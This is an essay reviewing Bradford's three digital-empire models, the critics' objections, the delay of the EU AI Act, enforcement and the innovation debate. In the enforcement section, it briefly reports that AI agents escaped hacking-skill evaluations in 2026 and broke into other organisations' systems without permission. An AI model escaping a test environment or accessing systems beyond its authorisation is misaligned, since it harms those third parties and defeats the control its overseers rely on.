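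Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act overregulates, was disappointed by the changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only gained time. If she is right that the substance has survived, the EU has not abandoned the rights-driven model. But the delay hurts the people the law is meant to protect. If a biased program rejects someone's job application in early 2027, the applicant cannot rely on the Act's high-risk requirements, and the legislature may postpone the deadline again.

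### Is the AI Act rights-driven in form?

The EU modelled the AI Act's high-risk rules on its product safety laws. Under those laws, a manufacturer of lifts or toys must make sure its product meets general safety requirements, usually by following detailed technical standards, and must show that it complies before selling it. The AI Act treats hiring software similarly. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspection.

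Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung argue in *The European Union's AI Act* (2025) that this design relies too heavily on companies' self-assessments and on standards from bodies in which industry has the strongest voice and few people are experts in fundamental rights. Engineers can agree on how much weight a lift cable must hold, but they cannot determine by measurement alone whether a hiring program that rejects more women than men is discriminating unlawfully, because that depends on whether the employer has a legal justification.

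The history of the standards supports this criticism. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the two European standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Regulators presume that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the matching part of the law. The lack of standards was one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, so the pace of technical committees helped determine when people would get the law's protection.

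In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue that product-safety law such as the AI Act protects values like fundamental rights only to a limited extent, so the Act's spread to other countries could work against the EU's own aims. Within the EU, the GDPR and the Charter of Fundamental Rights fill some of the gaps. A country that copied the Act without comparable laws would adopt its paperwork without much of the protection people have in the EU.

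Some parts of the Act are rights-driven in form as well as purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet. A company cannot make these practices lawful by documenting them better. Public bodies and some banks and insurers will also have to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it, though the Omnibus has postponed this duty. Bradford's "rights-driven" label accurately describes the Act's aims and bans, but the high-risk rules are based at least as much on the EU's older approach to regulating goods in a single market.

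### Enforcement and American pressure

The rules on general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information, examine models and order providers to correct problems. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* adds that the office has a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

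The first big case may concern AI agents that escaped from tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had done this during evaluations of hacking skills and had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The Commission asked both companies for more information in October, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December.

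Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, and some of them point to its exemption for research. The Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place "in real world conditions". Lawmakers probably didn't anticipate a test that was supposed to stay in a simulation but ended up inside another company's computers.

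American authorities are also responding to these events. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that one of the break-ins was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The market-driven and rights-driven systems thus produced similar demands on the same company, but through different methods. California has to prove its case under general law, while the Commission has a law written for AI models and a staff to examine them.

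If the Commission proceeds, this vertical battle between a regulator and two companies could easily become a horizontal one between governments. That has already happened with other EU digital laws. The Signal's *'Dependencies have become liabilities'* (2026) lists the EU's fines in 2025: €700 million for Meta and Apple together, €2.95 billion for Google and €120 million for X. That December, the American trade representative threatened to use "every tool at its disposal" against European measures, and the State Department then imposed visa sanctions on five Europeans, including the former commissioner Thierry Breton. Bradford told The Signal that American companies used to comply with EU rules eventually, even when they lobbied or sued, but that they now fight the rules and have enlisted the White House to help.

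American pressure probably made it easier to agree on delaying the high-risk rules, but Europe also had its own reasons. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that the delay had causes besides unreadiness. It notes that the Commission proposed the delay after lobbying by large technology companies, that the American commerce secretary linked tariff relief to changes in digital rules, and that some people inside the Commission and member states supported the pressure. But the standards bodies had already missed both of their deadlines when the Commission made its proposal. The United States would also have had more reason to target the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers, and those duties began on time. The Omnibus proposal also left alone the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content,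 although both had angered Silicon Valley, as CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* observes.

### How Bradford has revised the argument

Bradford has given up one of her main hopes, that the United States and the EU would form a cohesive coalition to lead an alliance of democracies. In *Digital Empires: A Response to Book Reviews* (2025), she writes that such a coalition "no longer seems within reach". She says that she never predicted how fundamentally American politics would change, and calls the weakening of American democracy her biggest disappointment.

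Bradford has also changed her account of how the models relate. The book already described American chip policy as a step towards China's approach. In the reply she adds government surveillance to the evidence, and in the interview with Sogeti, which followed the Omnibus proposal, she sees "a real convergence toward the state-driven model". She says "everyone is playing Beijing's game now", and includes Europe because it has adopted industrial policies to reduce its dependence on American and Chinese technology.

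The three powers have converged in trade and industrial policy, where all now subsidize or restrict technology for strategic reasons. They have converged much less in their rules about what AI may do to people. The United States has no general law on the subject, China imposes censorship, and the EU bans emotion recognition at work. Bradford acknowledges that the three empires "are still distinct, but the lines are blurring".

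Governments may also intervene more without imitating China. *Digital Disintegration*, an essay on sovereignty and AI, argues that the power of the private companies that control AI's key inputs is leading states to assert authority over digital infrastructure, alone or in selective alliances. Europe's intervention relies heavily on private capital. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, describe a programme that helps finance large computing centres and channels savings into start-ups, combined with deregulation, and call these measures the tools of the market.

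Bradford's confidence in the Brussels effect has fallen too. In August 2025 she wrote that it "could at least partly hold" for AI, and that Europe had insisted the AI Act was not up for negotiation. Three months later the Commission proposed to amend the Act. She told Sogeti that the "high-water mark" of Europe's regulatory leadership had passed. In the 2026 article she still thinks developers might apply EU rules worldwide to avoid training separate models, but only if the EU enforces the Act.

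In the same interview, Bradford now says that if companies follow the toughest standard everywhere, it "might earn them punishment elsewhere", for example if a platform removed speech in the United States because European law required it. This has larger consequences for her theory, because retaliation by another government raises the cost of extending an EU rule abroad. More companies will then find it cheaper to offer two versions of a product, even if the product is hard to divide.

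Bradford has not changed her mind about which model is best. She still denies that regulation is the main cause of Europe's weakness in technology, and she calls the choice between digital rights and innovation a false one. In the book she worried about weak enforcement, but in her 2025 reply she warns that the greatest threat to the EU's digital empire may be its own "dwindling internal commitment" to the rights-driven model.

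## What do critics say is wrong with the three models?

Bradford's revisions respond to political changes since 2023, but her academic critics argue that the models had problems from the start. Huq, the most thorough of them, accepts most of the facts in *Digital Empires* but disputes her explanation.

### Do interests explain policy better than ideas?

Bradford writes that the three powers regulate technology differently because they hold different economic theories, political ideologies and cultural identities. Huq thinks leaders' statements are a poor guide to their motives, so he looks at what governments have done. The American government has given its technology industry substantial support. Besides the early defence money, which Bradford acknowledges, federal tax credits and purchasing helped Apple develop the iPhone. In 2020 the Trump White House brokered a deal with TSMC, the Taiwanese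 company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, for a factory in Arizona. Two years later the CHIPS and Science Act authorized about $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing and created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in it. Bradford calls American subsidies decentralized and consistent with the country's preference for markets. Huq thinks this understates a pattern of government support that goes back decades.

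Huq also cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe how Washington uses private networks to exert power. By 2002 less than 1 percent of global internet traffic bypassed the United States, which made surveillance easier. In 2012 American and European officials pressed SWIFT, the messaging service behind most international bank payments, to cut off Iranian banks. In 2021 the Commerce Department pressed TSMC to hand over customer information, and the company complied because it depends on American patents, suppliers and buyers. Huq argues that if belief in free markets drove American policy, Washington would not keep using the infrastructure of those markets as a weapon.

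Huq makes a similar argument about Europe. The treaties of 1951 and 1957 that began European integration were meant to build a common market and did not mention individual rights. The European Court of Justice started reviewing European measures for rights violations only in 1969. Even in digital policy, Europe differs less from the United States than it seems to, since European law has long given platforms protection from liability similar to that of Section 230. Bradford acknowledges this similarity only in her last substantive chapter.

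Bradford can reply that each model describes only a central tendency, as Huq grants. But he says this makes her theory hard to falsify, because she can accept any contrary evidence and still insist that the tendency holds.

Some of his evidence against Bradford is weaker than the rest. The CHIPS Act refutes the idea that the American government stays out of the industry, but not the claim that it regulates the industry lightly. A government can pay a company to build a factory and still let it collect personal data almost without limit. Cutting Iran off from SWIFT is even less relevant to digital regulation. The early European treaties are weak evidence about laws written some sixty years later, particularly because the EU made its Charter of Fundamental Rights binding in 2009.

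Cohen has a better objection to the American model, arguing that a regime that looks hands-off consists of a great deal of law. The state defines markets, keeps the definition of unlawful conduct narrow and grants companies immunity, as Congress did by passing Section 230. Bradford could accept all this and keep the "market-driven" label, but it would then mean that the government works for private business rather than standing aside.

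Huq is right that Bradford doesn't say what would prove her wrong, though she could fix that by naming the decisive cases in advance. For example, it would count against the state-driven model if Beijing relaxed censorship so that its chatbots could learn from more text. A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that Bradford treats ideas as stable enough to explain why the powers differ, yet expects democracies to abandon the market-driven model after a series of scandals at technology companies. She needs to explain how public anger becomes law in some political systems and not in others, and the book doesn't. She may have seen the gap, since her 2026 list of publications includes *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, an article with Eileen Li and Matthew Waxman.

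Huq finds Bradford's Chinese model the most convincing of the three. Many governments have powerful surveillance tools, but China uses them on its whole population for political control. Huq cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who found that the party-state already had about 3.5 of every 1,000 people under surveillance before digital tools were widespread. Huq's one reservation is that Bradford may be too suspicious of Beijing's motives for restraining technology companies. The legal scholar Mark Jia has shown that Chinese privacy law responds to public anger about data misuse, and that the party gains legitimacy by presenting itself as the protector of privacy.

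### Does the EU enforce the rights it grants?

Huq thinks Bradford pays too much attention to the text of European laws and too little to their enforcement. Five years after the GDPR took effect, about 85 percent of the complaints filed with national authorities were still undecided, according to noyb, a privacy group that files such complaints itself. Huq also cites a 2021 study by Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz, which found that the law reduced the amount of personal data companies captured by about a tenth but made the people whose data they still captured easier to identify and track.

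Even a large fine may not settle a dispute. In January 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million over its legal basis for using personal data for advertising. Two months later Meta said it would switch to a different legal basis, and the dispute continued.

Bradford concedes in the book and in her 2025 reply to reviewers that enforcement is weak, but this damages her argument more than she acknowledges. If the EU keeps granting rights but leaves people waiting years to use them, that is evidence about its priorities as well as its competence. Part of the problem is institutional, because the EU leaves GDPR enforcement to national authorities. The AI Act will be a fairer test of European priorities in one respect, since the Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

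### Can a country follow more than one model?

Huq thinks Bradford blurs the difference between copying EU law and simply regulating more, and also treats the three models as if a country had to give up one to adopt another. But China's privacy law both protects consumers and strengthens the party. In the United States, the National Security Agency buys records of Americans' internet browsing from data brokers, so a lightly regulated market has given the state a means of surveillance that it didn't have to build.

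American market freedom can also help the Chinese state it is supposed to compete with. Huq draws on *Trafficking Data* (2023), in which the media scholar Aynne Kokas traces how personal data from American commerce reaches China. Chinese investors bought the dating app Grindr, and the Chinese manufacturer Haier bought GE Appliances. Kokas argues that such deals can bring intimate data within the Chinese government's reach because American law lets companies collect so much of it.

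In their review *Taking Empires Seriously*, Reichman and Purnhagen (2025) doubt that "rights-driven" describes even the European model well. They describe EU digital law as a set of layers, many of which regulate risk. Risk regulation acts before anyone knows whether harm will follow, whereas a right is a fixed protection that someone can enforce after a violation. They think the layers' common purpose is to limit the danger that companies or governments will use technology to control society.

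Bradford documents many such overlaps herself, and Tuchtfeld considers her comparisons of what the models share among the best parts of the book. The models still hold as descriptions of what each power puts first, but the objection weakens her forecast that democracies will leave the American model for the European one. If countries can combine the two, they may adopt a European-style privacy law and keep American-style rules for everything else. Huq adds that privacy, antitrust, taxation and content rules won't necessarily change together.

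### Does Huq's alternative predict better?

Huq replaces the three models with three "technopolitical regimes". He takes the term from the historian Gabrielle Hecht, who uses it to mean the linked people, companies, technologies and institutions that govern how technology develops. He thinks governments mostly pursue the interests of the elite within such a regime.

He calls the American regime "digital political capitalism", in which companies seek profits from public subsidies and the government relies on the same companies for surveillance and influence abroad. Each side therefore has reasons to protect the other. He calls the Chinese regime "party-state capitalism", in which the party's survival comes before any company's interests.

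Huq calls the EU a "regulatory simulacra state", meaning one that produces the appearance of strong regulation. The EU has few large technology companies to oppose new rules, and it leaves much of the enforcement to its member states. This makes strict laws easy to pass, and Huq thinks they serve partly as a way for Europe to assert its own virtue and relevance.

Huq says he isn't offering specific predictions, but his regimes have implications we can check. His American regime implies that Congress will pass only narrow limits on data collection. Consistent with this, Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app in 2024 but left similar collection by other apps mostly alone. Huq's footnotes also mention a law that fits less well, which bars data brokers from passing sensitive personal data to entities controlled by foreign adversaries.

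His account, in which officials and companies depend on each other, also explains how companies have behaved under the second Trump administration better than one in which the government stays out of the way. Tuchtfeld recalls Bradford's observation that technology companies used to restrain government surveillance through "minimal compliance and aggressive litigation". He thinks they have given up that resistance and now anticipate the president's wishes.

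Huq's scheme fits the European regime less well. If strict rules did the EU almost no political harm, it had little reason to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, yet it did so in 2026 amid worries about European competitiveness. For China, Huq and Bradford expect nearly the same behaviour. Huq's scheme is also at least as hard to falsify as Bradford's, since he can attribute laws that help companies to their influence and laws that hurt them to the interests of the state.

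Huq's approach is most useful for answering a question Bradford leaves open: why the United States and China are in conflict at all. Two countries can hold different values without becoming rivals. Huq points to American control over finance, communications and sea routes, which gives a rising China reason to build alternatives and the United States reason to stop it. On this view, digital rules such as the GDPR matter less than energy, money and military power.

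### Which countries are missing?

Cohen argues that India is building a fourth digital empire. In 2016 its telecoms regulator rejected Free Basics, a Facebook service that gave people free access to apps the company chose. India has also declined to join China's Digital Silk Road and banned more than 300 Chinese apps, including TikTok.

India has built its own system. Aadhaar, a national database, gives residents an identity number linked to their fingerprints and other biometric data. The India Stack, a set of shared software interfaces, lets public agencies and private companies use that identity to deliver benefits, payments and other services. Cohen doesn't present this as a better model. Critics say Aadhaar excludes some of the people it should serve and exposes others to fraud, and the Modi government has used its content rules to make platforms remove criticism.

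None of Bradford's models includes India's central idea, a public digital foundation on which private companies compete. India also combines European privacy ideas, Chinese content control and American enthusiasm for start-ups, which one could take as support for her choice of models. But others have taken up the idea her models omit. Tuchtfeld notes that two European projects, the EuroStack and Germany's Deutschland-Stack, use the India Stack as a point of reference.

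Tuchtfeld's other example is Brazil, where judges have led the fight with technology companies. In 2019, the Supreme Court opened an inquiry into false news about its members and attacks on them. Justice Alexandre de Moraes later ordered the removal of thousands of posts. When X hid some of them only from users in Brazil, he demanded their removal worldwide, and in 2024 he banned the platform for disobeying his orders. Bradford usually describes vertical battles as conflicts between companies and legislators or regulators, so the case adds judges to her account. It also shows a country outside the three powers she studies trying to impose its rules globally.

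Huq extends the complaint to Africa, saying Bradford treats African countries as objects of Chinese power although they make their own rules. The African Union's Malabo Convention, for instance, covers cybersecurity, electronic transactions and personal data in one agreement, and much of it doesn't follow EU law. Huq sees an old habit of treating Europe as the political archetype for everyone else. The criticism is partly unfair, because Bradford explains why governments that buy Chinese networks find them attractive, but she says much less about the rules those governments write.

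In her reply, Bradford agrees that Brazil and India deserve more attention and says she left them out partly because the book was already so broad. She isn't ready to call them digital empires, because their global reach doesn't yet compare with that of the United States, China or the EU. That is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the problem with her two-pole forecast, since India and Brazil are two of the world's largest democracies and neither is simply moving towards the EU's model.

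Reichman and Purnhagen think the list of powers could change as well. The United States and several Pacific countries, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada, take part in a privacy scheme that meets most but not all of the GDPR's requirements. If a region with lighter rules came to match Europe's purchasing power, the EU would have to choose between relaxing its rules and losing business.

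They also raise the issue of "data colonialism", in which foreign governments and companies take control of the data that people elsewhere produce. European law can protect people against this. But they suggest that the Brussels effect may itself be colonial, because it imposes rules on people who had no part in making them and because proving compliance can require sending data to Europe. The criticism is strongest where market pressure leaves a poor country's exporters little choice, and weaker where an elected legislature has studied a European law and decided to borrow from it.

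### Are states still in charge?

Cohen thinks Bradford is wrong to put states at the centre. In the book, governments compete to regulate technology while their methods of governing stay much the same. Cohen argues that technology companies have changed those methods.

She gives the example of a law that forbids a company to use race in its decisions. A machine-learning system can infer race from other data and reproduce the same pattern of disadvantage, even if nobody enters anyone's race. An individual right may not help much either, because if someone refuses to share a fact about herself, the system can estimate it from data about people like her.

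Competition law has a similar problem. Cohen says a large platform isn't an ordinary market, because the company designs the auctions and rankings that match buyers with sellers. Breaking up a monopoly won't necessarily make that design fair. Regulators increasingly rely on companies' internal procedures, outside auditors and transparency reports, but Cohen says the transparency reports disclose only superficial information about how the systems work.

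Bradford does account for private power. Vertical battles are half of her framework, and she recognizes that platforms are partners in governing. China's campaign against its technology companies after 2020 also shows that a determined state can still discipline them. American companies now seek Washington's help against European regulators, which they would hardly need if states no longer mattered. According to Wentker and Tuchtfeld, another reviewer, Stefania Di Stefano, argues that companies exploit conflicts between governments to win their own disputes with regulators. Her argument fits Bradford's framework.

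Cohen's criticism is therefore more persuasive about what regulation can achieve than about who makes the rules. If she is right, the EU could win the contest Bradford describes, with its laws copied everywhere, and still not know how to keep a recommendation algorithm from violating people's rights.

### Do European rules hold back innovation?

The most politically influential objection is that Europe regulates technology because it cannot produce its own, and that this regulation keeps it from doing so. In early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit that the EU was "late to the race" because of its digital rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025).

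The gap between European and American technology companies is not in dispute. Bradford (2024) reports in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that European companies made up less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, compared with 73 percent for American ones. American companies also invested six times as much in AI as European ones.

She blames fragmented markets, scarce capital, bankruptcy law and immigration policy in both the book and the article, but the article explains more about how the first two hold companies back. Member states apply even common rules differently, so a start-up that succeeds in one country faces new costs in the next. European start-ups also depend heavily on bank loans, and according to The Regulatory Review's summary, she argues that banks avoid risks that American venture capitalists accept.

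The timing mostly supports Bradford's defence. Amazon, Google and Facebook all became dominant before the GDPR began to apply in 2018. Europe had had a data protection directive since 1995, but its liability rules for platforms resembled American ones. Huq's point about that resemblance weakens Bradford's typology but supports her defence. The defence is weaker for AI, because ChatGPT appeared in 2022, when the GDPR already applied.

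Critics also have evidence that the rules do harm. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025) says the GDPR led to fewer new apps, less web tracking and fewer venture capital deals, and predicts that the AI Act will add complexity. EPICENTER is a privately funded network of free-market think tanks. Less tracking was one of the law's aims, so it is hardly a harm, but the declines in new apps and deals are harder to dismiss.

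In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that strengthened the critics' position. Draghi complained about the number of digital laws and regulators, but like Bradford, he also blamed the fragmented single market and the shortage of finance for growing companies. She says the report nevertheless shifted EU policy from protecting digital rights to asking whether protecting them did too much harm to Europe's economy. The Commission then shelved a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

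Nobody can yet measure the full cost of the AI Act, because most of its duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect. The survey of developers reported by the FII Institute, a foundation backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, is limited evidence because it relies on companies' own accounts of rules they may dislike.

Bradford also separates regulation from fragmentation too neatly. If 27 countries apply a privacy law in different ways, the law is part of the fragmentation. CERRE, a Brussels think tank funded partly by its members, who include regulators and technology companies, blames both an incomplete single market and fragmented, sometimes poor-quality regulation in *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025). Its *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) adds that weak rules can impose costs without changing behaviour, while very strict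 ones can drive companies out of a market. It favours ambitious goals with freedom over how to meet them. Cohen argues that rules can direct innovation as well as impede it, and cites the clean-energy research that European environmental laws have encouraged.

Bradford explains more convincingly than her critics why Europe has no Google. But she has not shown that complying with Europe's rules is cheap, and that cost matters to a small company deciding whether to launch a product, whatever first caused Europe to fall behind. Still, if her explanation is right, postponing the AI Act will do little on its own for European technology, because start-ups will still face cautious banks and harsh bankruptcy laws.
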